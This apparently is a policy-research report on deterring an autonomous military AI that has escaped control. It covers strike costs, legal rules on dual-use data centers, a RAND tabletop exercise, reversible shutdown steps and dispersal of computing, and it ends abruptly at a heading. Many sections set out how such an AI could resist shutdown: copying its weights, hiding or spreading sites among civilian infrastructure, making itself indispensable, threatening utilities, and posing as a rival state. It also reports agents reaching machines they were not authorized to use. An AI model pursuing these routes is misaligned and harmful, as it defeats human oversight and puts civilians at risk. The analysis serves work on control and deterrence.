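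### When the AI is the one to be deterred

MAIM is meant to stop a government from finishing an AI, whereas an autonomous military AI already exists. A delay of a few weeks might barely matter to a research project but could ruin an attack that depended on surprise. The objection that sabotage only causes delay is therefore weaker here, unless the AI can rebuild and try again.

The objection by Rehman and colleagues also applies differently to an AI. A government that complies gives up its project, but an AI that complies could keep its machines and continue its permitted work, so restraint would be worth much more to it than a failed attack. If compliance meant shutdown, the AI would be in the same position as the government and might as well attempt the attack.

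The escalation ladder could backfire against an AI. Between governments, minor sabotage is a warning that leaves time to back down, but an AI could use that time to copy its weights elsewhere. The threat of wider hostilities at the top of the ladder would also deter an AI much less, because it might not care about the cities and economies that a government has to protect. States would therefore have reason to skip the early steps, but a large first strike is harder to justify if the monitors might be wrong.

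The target is also harder to find, because an autonomous AI might run inside data centers that belong to somebody else. Wildeford and Delaney ask, "Who do you punish when an autonomous swarm with no clear operator attacks you?" Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because states would strike a visible project before it succeeded. States would still have to know which machines to hit. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on a similar problem that RAND has run four times. Participants playing senior American officials had to work out what a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant for national security and recommend a response.

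Much would depend on whether the government whose territory the AI was on knew that it had lost control of the AI. If it knew, it could invite other states to help or cut the power itself, which would make the threat more credible than anything in MAIM. If it believed that the AI was still obeying orders, it would defend the data centers as its own, and strikes would again risk war between states.

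States can also lower the AI's chance of success without striking anything. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military capabilities. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Both proposals address rivalry between states, but resilience would also help against an AI that nobody could locate. In the running example, if more resilient human systems cut the AI's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.55 before any strike, the strikes would need only about a 27 percent chance of stopping it, down from 43 percent.

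## What carrying out the threat would cost

The threat of strikes can deter an AI only if it expects governments to order them. Governments might hesitate, because people use the same electricity, networks and cloud services as the AI. In the earlier example, governments had a 70 percent chance of agreeing to strike, which was just enough to deter the AI. If fear of disrupting these services lowered that to 60 percent, the overall chance of stopping the AI would fall from 45 to 38 percent, and the AI would act.

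The damage a strike would cause weakens deterrence by punishment more than deterrence by denial. During an attack, a government can weigh that damage against the harm the strike would prevent. After the attack, a strike does just as much damage but prevents nothing unless the AI could attack again. An AI might therefore expect humans to threaten punishment and then decide not to carry it out.

The evidence comes from strikes on data centers in 2026, legal commentary on those strikes, and a tabletop exercise. No government has had to decide whether to shut down an uncontrolled AI that its own people or armed forces relied on.

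### Shared dependence

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* reports disruption to email, payments and navigation. The sites also housed three supercomputers, so an attack on the supercomputers would have put those services at risk too. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, a Romanian summary of Politico's coverage, compares such strikes to bombing a power station that serves both an army and civilians. A government acting against an AI at home would do this kind of harm to its own population rather than to an enemy, as Ukraine did.

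Officials might not know how much harm carrying out the threat would do. RUSI finds that most states lack a detailed picture of which critical services depend on which cloud sites. A minister asked to approve a strike might be unable to find out in time whether it would take down hospital records. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 legal paper, considers an AI built into power grids, communication networks and the financial system, and foresees no way to shut it down without consequences that might disrupt civilization.

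An AI could deliberately make an attack more harmful to other people by mixing its work with theirs. Suppose it needs 16,000 accelerators. If they fill one site, attackers can destroy that site and little else. If the AI instead uses 5 percent of the accelerators at each of 20 sites of the same size, attackers have to destroy 320,000 accelerators to eliminate its 16,000, and the other 304,000 serve other people. Software can separate military and civilian data inside a cloud, but Lawfare notes that both may still rely on the same physical equipment.

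The AI could also make itself useful by scheduling trains, balancing the power grid or processing medical scans. People would then lose those services if it stopped. Emerson's point about mutual dependence applies here, because the AI would gain power over its state without making a threat.

The AI could also make threats, such as shutting down the water systems it controls if anyone cuts its electricity. The outcome might then depend on how long each side could hold out. An AI that can run for eight days on reduced power could outlast a city whose hospitals have fuel for only four days. But carrying out the threat would use up the AI's leverage, because a government whose water systems had already failed would have less to lose by striking.

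### On the threatener's own soil

A government has the most options when the AI runs on its own territory, because it can cut the power or seize the site without a missile strike. It also faces fewer problems with international law. A paper from the Australian Army Research Centre on autonomous cyber weapons concludes that states can lawfully use them when the effects stay within their own territory. If the effects reach other states, the operation could be an unlawful use of force unless the state is acting in self-defense.

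Carrying out the threat would mainly weaken the state's own defenses. The American military's Maven system runs on Amazon's cloud, and Ukraine's Delta system, which gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, also runs on a public cloud. If an autonomous military AI ran a country's air defense, switching it off might invite attack by a neighbor. A government already at war would find that risk hardest to accept, and the AI would be able to detect when the war was going badly.

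The AI might also run the command system that would carry the order to strike. It could then read, delay or change the order, and move copies of itself before the strike arrived. Officials would need a way to give the order without the AI, such as messengers or a separate radio network. If the AI controlled the air defenses around its data centers, it could also fire on the aircraft sent to attack them.

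### On an ally's soil or a rival's

An ally's government could disconnect the AI just as easily, but it would first have to agree that the danger was real. The ally's population would bear most of the damage, while the threatener might get most of the benefit. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft argues that the Gulf states suffered this way in 2026 because, by hosting American computing, they had become part of American strategic infrastructure without fully understanding the military implications. Allies who drew that conclusion from the war might demand a veto over any strike.

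Striking the AI's data centers in an allied country without that country's consent could do the United States more harm than the benefit of destroying them would justify, because it relies on its partners for bases, intelligence and chips. An AI might therefore consider an allied country a relatively safe place to run.

*Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that a country's military computing may be located in neutral states, so an enemy that destroyed it could spread the war to them. The host country may not know what its data centers are being used for. Israel's military reportedly stored intelligence on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands.

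A strike on a rival's territory would be an act of war unless the rival consented. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the destruction of data centers a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and adds that past sabotage mostly took place in wartime. The AI would thus benefit from its host country's ability to retaliate, even if that country did not want to protect it.

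Some states claim a right to use force against an armed group in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to stop the group. The United States used this argument to justify its strikes on Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Many governments reject the argument, and a nuclear-armed rival would be unlikely to accept it as an excuse for bombing its data centers.

### The law on targets that civilians also use

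The law of armed conflict divides objects into military objectives, which armed forces may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) points out that "dual-use" is not a legal category. An object with both civilian and military uses counts as a military objective if it meets the definition of one.

A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization must offer a definite military advantage at the time. "Purpose" here means future use. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, applies this test to the Gulf strikes. A data center that runs military AI or stores intelligence would meet the test, but a contract between its owner and an army would not be enough.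 Having once been used to train a military model would not be enough either, if the site no longer did any military work. A threat to destroy an AI's old training campus as punishment could therefore be unlawful unless the AI was going to use the campus again.

Attackers who are unsure whether an object is military must generally treat it as civilian. Iran had to establish that the data centers had a military use before striking them, so its claim that it struck to find out what they did for its enemies is no defense. Nobody has shown publicly that the damaged sites were used for military work, and Just Security reaches no final verdict on the strikes. The attacks were illegal if the sites had no present or almost certain future military use.

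Even when a site is a military objective, the rule of proportionality forbids attacking it if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether that harm includes damage to civilian servers that share a building with military ones. The United States and Israel leave the civilian servers out of the calculation because they treat an indivisible building as entirely military, while the International Committee of the Red Cross counts them.

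Under both views, attackers must consider foreseeable indirect injuries and deaths, such as those that would follow if a hospital lost a critical service. Inconvenience does not count, and lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function without physical damage ever counts. Much of what people lost in the Gulf, such as access to banking apps, is therefore outside the calculation unless it led to physical harm.

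The proportionality rule could protect an AI that has many copies. Destroying one site would bring little military advantage because the AI would keep most of its capacity, but the harm to civilians would be no smaller. Governments could reply that lawyers should judge a coordinated attack on all the sites as a whole, as several states do for large operations.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. If a cyber operation could shut the AI out of its servers with the same military effect as a missile, they would have to choose the cyber operation, at least in the Red Cross's view. Destroying the servers is therefore hard to justify while disconnecting the AI might still work.

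Whether the Yandex strikes were lawful depends heavily on facts that outsiders lack. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, thinks they probably broke the law, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák restates the two-part definition and adds that hosting propaganda accounts alone would not make a data center a lawful target.

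Commanders who carry out the threat can be personally liable. The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for Russian military leaders over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. It has held that an attack can be a crime against civilians even if it also had a legitimate military target. An AI might therefore doubt that officers would black out a city to cut power to one data center, though the warrants did not end Russia's attacks on the grid.

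### Does the law fit an AI that belongs to no state?

States broadly agree that existing international law covers military AI, according to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. They have mostly discussed systems that armies develop and use. It is less clear whether the law of armed conflict covers an AI that follows its own goals, because that law applies to fighting between states or to prolonged fighting involving organized armed groups. A single AI is not a state, and courts have never had to decide whether it could be an armed group.

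The AI's legal status may not matter much. At home, a government could use domestic law to disconnect or seize a data center. Abroad, a strike without the host's consent would itself start an armed conflict between the two states, so the rules on targets would apply regardless. Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment started such conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain.

The state that lost control would also find it hard to disown the AI. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) holds that an armed force's conduct is the conduct of its state, no matter what carries out the individual action. It bases this on the rules of state responsibility that the United Nations' legal experts drew up in 2001. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, likewise writes that states always answer for malfunctions of their own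 weapons. Albader considers force majeure, an excuse for events outside a state's control, but the excuse fails if the state helped cause the situation, as it probably would have by fielding the AI.

A government might be reluctant to admit that it had lost control of its AI, because asking for help could mean accepting legal responsibility for everything the AI had done. The victims' governments could make an early warning more likely by promising not to seek full compensation from a state that gave one.

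It is also unclear whether the people who maintain the AI's infrastructure could lawfully be attacked. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. A 2026 paper on civilian cyber operations finds that this test does not work for systems that act alone after a person has set them up. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that this is because the test assumes identifiable human actors between the civilian's act and the harm. UNIDIR leaves open whether the staff of a data center that serves both civilians and an army could lose their protection. A mechanic who repairs the AI's generators might believe that their own government ordered the work.

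### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues tested how officials might respond to a similar crisis by running a two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Across the four runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators had found that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents had since spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. Their motives were unknown, and they did not communicate.

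The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the spread |

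The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess about who had attacked would have had serious consequences. An AI could exploit this by making its attack look like the work of a rival state. It might then escape retaliation for a week or more while its opponents prepared to fight each other.

Players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening cyber defenses, isolating data centers that attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. In every run, they doubted that the United States could shut down computer-controlled machinery widely. They preferred to switch off only the riskiest systems, but they did not know which those were or how to work with all the companies that owned them. They also wanted estimates of the social and economic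 damage their emergency measures would cause.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to strike back. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to electromagnetic pulse weapons, but many players thought the agents had already spread too far for an effective response.

The exercise is better evidence about the problems officials would face than about deterrence. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the AI could not react to a threat. The scenario also withheld the attacker's identity at first, which partly explains why the players thought identifying the attacker was so important. Still, people with government experience found no ready plan for a limited shutdown, and an AI could reasonably infer that a threat to carry one out was weak.

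### Why reversible steps are more believable

A government could disconnect a data center from its networks, or have the utility cut its power in a planned sequence, and restore both later. This would require much less certainty than destroying the site. Suppose an attack by the AI would cause the government a loss of 100. The government gains by acting if the chance that the alarm is genuine, times the chance that the step works, times 100, exceeds the loss from taking the step. The values below are invented.

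| Step | Cost | Chance of stopping a real attack | Certainty needed before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection for a day | 2 | 50 percent | More than 4 percent |
| Controlled power cut for three days | 6 | 60 percent | More than 10 percent |
| Destruction | 40 | 80 percent | More than 50 percent |

If monitors were 30 percent sure that an attack had begun, the government would gain from either of the milder steps but not from destruction. Even if they were completely sure, the power cut would be a better choice than destruction, with a net gain of 54 compared with 40. But against an AI with full fuel tanks, the power cut might work only 20 percent of the time. Its net gain would then fall to 14, and destruction would be the better choice for a government sure of the attack.

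Reversible steps also help with assurance. If a false alarm takes the AI offline for a day, it can resume its work afterward, so it has less reason to fear human mistakes.

Short disconnections make poor punishments because the AI loses little from them. In the earlier example, data centers were worth 4 units a year to the AI, and it lost 40 units if they were gone permanently. It would lose only about a third of a unit from a month without them. The threat of disconnection is therefore believable mainly as denial, when even a short interruption could ruin an attack.

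Companies can take such steps too. In 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some cloud services, which the unit had reportedly used to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft did this without destroying any computers or getting permission to enter foreign territory. But Israel also used Amazon's cloud, so its military still had computing after losing one supplier.

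### Arrangements made in advance

Much of the harm from carrying out the threat depends on decisions that governments and companies make before a crisis. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that peacetime choices about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians in war. An attack on a data center far from cities would endanger fewer people. A data center on its own electrical circuit could lose power without blacking out the neighborhood. Its power switch should work by hand, because an AI might control the software. Some of the RAND players also wanted shutdown switches physically built into machines.

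Parties to a conflict already have a duty to take feasible measures to protect civilians under their control from attack. Just Security suggests that armies avoid data centers that serve civilians, or at least keep their own work in physically separate ones. Amazon makes self-contained data centers for the US Department of Defense that could serve this purpose. If an army must share, it could avoid sites that hold health or banking data. Armies may resist, because commercial clouds offer computing power they can't match. A separate military site is also easier for an ordinary enemy to identify.

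The state's own defenses would still need a way to operate without the AI, because separation would not protect them. Crews could practice running air defense by hand, which would be less effective but would leave the country some protection during a shutdown. RAND's players also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and in one run they wanted communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised. If such backups worked, the AI would lose some of the leverage it gained by making itself useful.

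Governments would also have to agree on who could give the order. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure on high-risk systems, but it does not cover systems used only for military purposes. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further. It would allow limited force against a state that broke its ban on building superintelligence too early, as a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and only until the threat was gone. These conditions are explicit because deterrence is central to the agreement and clear limits might prevent misuse.

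Under a similar treaty for military AI, each state could consent in advance to outside help if it lost control of a system. A strike on a rival's soil could then be lawful assistance, though the rival might deny that it had lost control or withdraw its consent. The players in RAND's game wanted a private channel to China for such an emergency.

Different steps could also require different levels of authority. Heads of government could reserve the decision to destroy a site, while a duty officer or the site's operator could disconnect it at once and ask for approval afterward. This would shorten the delay, and a mistaken disconnection would interrupt service for a day.

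## Dispersal: spreading and hiding what the AI runs on

While governments prepare to carry out a threat, an autonomous military AI can disperse its computing to survive it. How much this weakens the threat depends on whether the AI needs only a copy of itself to survive or needs enough accelerators to continue its plan. The evidence comes from arithmetic, engineering tests, studies of satellite images, and the history of factories and nuclear programs that states dispersed under attack.

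### Four ways to disperse

To carry out a threat against a site, attackers have to find, reach and destroy it, then do the same to any other site that could take over its work. The four kinds of dispersal interfere with different parts of this process.

| Kind of dispersal | What it makes harder | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Many sites | Destroying enough of them in time | Suppliers, software and links that the sites share |
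| Hidden sites | Finding the targets | Power use, heat, chip purchases and construction |
| Hardened sites | Destroying a target after finding it | Electricity, cooling and network links from outside |
| Sites out of reach | Getting to the target, or getting permission to strike it | Repairs, resupply and the host's cooperation |

An autonomous military AI might start with some of this protection, because armed forces already keep their secret computing in guarded facilities.

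### Survival and strength

Suppose the AI divides its accelerators equally among n sites, and attackers find and destroy each site with probability 0.9. If the sites fail independently, the chance that the AI loses all of them is 0.9ⁿ.

| Number of sites | Chance of losing all of them | Average share of accelerators left | Chance of keeping at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
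| 5 | 59 percent | 10 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 20 | 12 percent | 10 percent | Less than 0.001 percent |
| 50 | 0.5 percent | 10 percent | Practically zero |

With 50 sites, the AI is almost certain to have at least one left, but on average it keeps only five. Adding sites hurts an AI that needs half its accelerators, because with a single site it has a 10 percent chance of keeping everything, while with 20 it will almost certainly keep only a few. Adding sites alone doesn't reduce the 90 percent of its computing that the AI expects to lose, so if it values that computing, the threat of punishment is as strong as before. Denial also still works if the AI's plan needs much more than a tenth of the accelerators.

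The AI could compensate by acquiring far more accelerators than it needs. If it needs 16,000 and spreads 160,000 over 50 sites, it has about a 57 percent chance of having enough left after the strikes. However, 160,000 accelerators would be about 0.8 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and are much harder to acquire and power unnoticed than 16,000.

Hiding sites helps the AI both survive and keep its strength. The 0.9 in the example could come from a 95 percent chance of finding a site and a 95 percent chance of destroying it once found. If hiding cuts the chance of finding each site to 50 percent, the AI keeps slightly more than half its accelerators on average. With 20 sites, its chance of keeping at least half rises from almost nothing to about two in three. Hardening the sites so that each had a 50 percent chance of being destroyed once found would give the same result in this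 calculation, but attackers could return to a buried site or cut off its power.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that one discovery, such as a payment record or a flaw in shared software, lets attackers find and destroy every site. To keep each site's overall chance of destruction at 90 percent, suppose that attackers otherwise destroy each site independently with a probability of 87.5 percent. The chance of losing all 50 sites is then about 20 percent instead of 0.5 percent, and adding sites cannot bring it below 20 percent.

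Losing some sites could also make the others more likely to survive, because the first strikes would warn the AI. Attackers with few missiles would have to strike in waves, and the AI could move its work between waves. If the attackers could hit only ten sites before the AI finished its plan, an AI with 50 sites would keep at least 80 percent of its accelerators.

### Training over distant sites

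Ordinary training ties an AI to a few large sites because the machines exchange updates every few seconds. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then share only the accumulated change. Epoch AI reports that sites using the original version, DiLoCo, could exchange updates as rarely as once every 500 steps, which cut the data they sent by a factor of 500 with a small loss of quality.

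Google DeepMind has since developed a version in which the sites don't wait for each other. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and a site that drops out can rejoin later. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods of synchronizing the sites. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional training.

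The same method helps training survive failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every half minute. With the chips split into eight independent groups, 88 percent of the computing time went to useful work. The figure for conventional training was 58 percent if it could continue on the remaining machines, and 27 percent if it couldn't. The method can also use borrowed machines. In one test, raising the number of groups from 4 to 16 whenever extra machines were available cut training time by 38 percent.

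These results come from models of at most 12 billion parameters. They also involve scattered chip failures, which are milder than permanently losing several sites in one day. At a larger scale, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 GPUs at two sites 1,000 kilometers apart, and reports more than 96 percent of the speed of a single site. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the equipment. Two well-connected data centers are also still easy to find.

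Volunteers have trained smaller models over the ordinary internet. The *Agora* project trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model more than eight times that size, trained in a similar way by anyone who chose to join. The model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, though the comparison did not control for differences in data and methods.

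Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading models. Computing was growing by a factor of 20 a year for the internet projects and 5 for the leading ones, which would close the gap in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts it will close that soon, because volunteer networks would run out of machines to recruit. Spreading the work also wastes computing. Eight groups of machines do about as well as a single group with two-thirds of their computing, and Epoch's rough extrapolation is that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a central site.

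An AI could therefore retrain itself for a new task on scattered machines, but building a frontier successor that way would be much harder. *Against racing to AGI* argues that progress in distributed training will eventually make large data centers unnecessary for advancing AI, so threats against them can work only for a limited time. Epoch's figures suggest that this could be several years.

Companies still prefer single campuses because, as Epoch AI explains, separate sites need more permits and more complicated scheduling, and the links between them can fail. But American requests for grid connections above 200 megawatts (MW) take more than 55 months to process, so smaller sites are often easier to power. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join distant clusters, but warns that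 two linked clusters do not behave like one. An AI could use these commercial networks to disperse its own training.

### Running on less hardware

An AI can run on much smaller machines than it needs for training. NVIDIA (2026) described running what it calls "frontier-class" models on eight DGX Spark desktop computers. Each has 128 gigabytes of memory, so eight can hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with almost no memory left over. Together they draw less than 2 kilowatts, compared with 24 kilowatts for the 16 accelerators assumed earlier for one copy of the AI.

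A thousand such sets would need about 1.9 MW, and the AI could spread them over hundreds of ordinary offices. But a DGX Spark reads its memory only about a twelfth as fast as an H100, so each copy would work slowly and handle few tasks at once. This might be enough to plan an operation over weeks, but probably not to direct a thousand drones.

An AI could also save its best hardware by using open-weight models, which anyone can download, for routine work at scattered sites. It could do this without stealing anything or attracting attention. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the lag stays that short, destroying every copy of a military AI's own weights would still leave models almost as capable on other people's machines, though those models would not share its goals unless someone trained them to.

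### Computing in orbit

Satellites would put computing beyond the reach of soldiers, police and most missiles. The planned systems are far larger than anything in operation. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025, and Google said the same month that it aimed to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In early 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

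Running a thousand copies of the AI in the earlier example takes about 24 megawatts. In orbit, solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight produce about 270 watts per square meter, so running the copies on satellites would take roughly 90,000 square meters of panels, or about 12 soccer fields. The satellites would also need large radiators, because they can lose heat only by radiation. If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, the AI would need 240 of them.

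Computers in orbit would be far away but not hidden, since governments and even amateurs track satellites. China, India, Russia and the United States have all destroyed satellites of their own in weapons tests. Destroying hundreds would leave debris that endangered everyone else's satellites, so the threat might be hard to believe. States could more easily refuse to launch replacements. Nobody can yet routinely replace failed accelerators in orbit, so the AI's supply of working ones would shrink. The satellites' owner could probably also switch them off from the ground, unless the AI had taken over the controls.

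### Finding a hidden data center

Large data centers are hard to hide during construction. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, which gives observers many chances to notice. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes multi-gigawatt campuses as easy to track and compares their size to half of Manhattan.

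Analysts can estimate a site's power from the chillers and cooling towers visible in satellite images, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes. Heat can show when a site starts running. SatVu, a satellite company, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its thermal images often reveal this days or weeks before any public announcement. SatVu has a commercial interest in this claim, which concerns companies that had little reason to hide their heat.

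Success in finding commercial sites may be a poor guide to finding secret ones. Epoch usually knows where to look because of news reports and its own earlier research, but a military project could avoid publicity and public permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that satellite images are useful partly because they don't depend on such disclosures.

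Small sites are a larger gap. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW are less likely to be discovered, and that together they could hold a significant amount of AI computing. If the AI divided the 24 MW site in the earlier example among 50 buildings, each would draw 480 kilowatts, about as much as 500 American homes. An AI that took over machines in an existing building would need no construction and perhaps produce no extra heat, so only the owner's records might expose it.

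Chip purchases offer another clue, but the records would have to be extremely accurate. An AI with 16,000 accelerators would hold less than 0.1 percent of the world's total. If governments could account for 99 percent of accelerators, the other 1 percent would be enough for about 12 such AIs. Purchase records would be much more useful against an AI that needed 1.6 million accelerators.

People may be harder to hide than machines. Someone has to lease each building, maintain its generators and replace its failed parts. If each site had a 2 percent chance of exposure through one of these people, an AI with 50 sites would have a 64 percent chance of having at least one exposed. The person involved might also know about other sites, so one exposure could lead to the loss of several.

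Poor detection also endangers people who have nothing to do with the AI. *Against racing to AGI* warns that when projects go into hiding, a state might fire missiles at a data center because it wrongly believes a dangerous system is there. In the earlier cost example, a government had to be more than 50 percent sure of an attack before destruction was worthwhile. Doubt about the location would raise that threshold, and the AI might expect the government to wait.

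### Whether an AI could obtain sites of its own

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the separate skills an AI would need to copy itself onto new machines. In 15 of the 20 task groups, the best model completed most of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. Models could rent cloud machines and copy weights past simple security, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to the limits of current systems.

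In two incidents that came to light in July 2026, AI agents reached machines they were not authorized to use. METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a test had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during badly configured security tests. Getting into a machine is much easier than using thousands of accelerators for weeks, because the owner would notice the missing capacity. But these incidents make it harder to assume that an AI would stay where its operators had put it.

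In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky writes that humans who realized AIs were trying to defeat them could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. For lasting protection, the AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories.

Karnofsky suggests several ways AIs could get a headquarters. They could recruit people to buy or rent the property, so that it officially belonged to humans. The AIs could also make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work, use weapons they already operated to defend some territory, or make a deal with a government. The headquarters might then grow until people hesitated to attack it, as they do with many small countries, and the AIs could put it underground or split it among many places.

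He calls these scenarios speculative, and he assumes that AIs with roughly human abilities coordinate against humanity. He also expects that whoever created the first such AI could run several hundred million copies, which is hard to reconcile with hiding. At 24 kilowatts per copy, 100 million would draw 2,400 gigawatts, or 20 times the capacity of all the world's data centers. A secret headquarters could hold thousands of copies on current hardware, but millions would need far more efficient machines. Thousands could still be enough for a military campaign, and an AI inside an army might get its headquarters by asking for a secure base.

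### German factories in 1943 and 1944

Germany dispersed two industries under bombardment, and both recovered. After the American raid on Schweinfurt in August 1943, the town's ball-bearing output in September was 35 percent of its earlier level, according to the Strategic Bombing Survey. Despite further raids, production had fully recovered by the autumn of 1944. During the recovery, which took about a year, Germany also drew on stocks and on bearings from elsewhere.

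Aircraft factories recovered faster. Allied bombers concentrated on them in February 1944, yet the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. By one count, Germany moved the work of 27 main plants into 729 smaller ones, some in caves and mines. According to the Survey, Germany produced 15,596 aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944. Part of this increase came from building small fighters instead of bombers and from making better use of factories that had been running below capacity.

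Dispersal reduced efficiency. Factories lost production while they moved, and the small plants needed more tools and supervisors than the large ones had. These small plants also had to send parts to one another by rail, so the Allied attacks on the railways in late 1944 disrupted aircraft production even where the plants were intact. The loss of efficiency is hard to measure because Germany was reorganizing the industry and lengthening shifts at the same time.

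Dispersing the factories also didn't protect the fuel their aircraft needed, which came from synthetic-oil plants that the Allies were bombing. An AI with hundreds of hidden sites could be similarly vulnerable if all of them relied on one satellite network or one bank account.

Germany dispersed these industries mainly after the raids began, which was possible because the war lasted long enough. An AI whose plan took only a few weeks would have to disperse beforehand. That could take months, and monitors would have a chance to notice it before any attack.

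### Nuclear programs after Osirak and the strikes on Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq responded by moving to secret uranium enrichment at several sites. Historians broadly agree that its effort to build a weapon became larger and more secret after the raid. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, claimed that the program grew from 400 people to 7,000, though others have questioned his reliability.

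Concealing Iraq's new nuclear program worked well against bombing. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear targets on its list. United Nations inspectors later found more than 20 sites involved in the program, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey*. But the program was slow. It relied heavily on an enrichment method that used enormous amounts of electricity, and after almost ten years Iraq still had no bomb.

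Iran both hid and hardened its Fordow enrichment plant by building it inside a mountain. Western governments discovered the plant during construction and exposed it in 2009, about two years before it began enriching uranium. In June 2025 the United States struck Fordow and two other nuclear sites with some of its largest conventional weapons. American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years.

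The strikes were less effective against what Iran could move. Before the strikes, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. This would fit in a few dozen containers that ordinary trucks could carry. Afterward, Iran restricted inspections, and in November 2025 the agency still could not verify where the uranium was. An AI's weights are far easier to move than uranium, but its accelerators, like centrifuges, are bulky and slow to replace.

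Both programs became harder to observe after the attacks. A government or an AI that expected strikes on its known data centers would have the same reason to move its computing to sites that outsiders could not count. Inspections might prevent this if states promised not to strike the sites they could see, since the AI would then gain less from hiding. But the AI would have to trust that promise while giving its opponents a list of targets.

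## Self-sufficiency: when the AI could do without human industry

Hidden and hardened sites still need spare parts, fuel and people to do physical work. An AI that could supply its own parts and fuel and do the physical work itself would not be vulnerable to an embargo or to mechanics refusing to work, though a missile could still destroy its machines. Evidence on when this might happen consists mostly of forecasts, while evidence on how humans and an AI would behave as that point approached comes from formal models.

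### Stages of self-sufficiency

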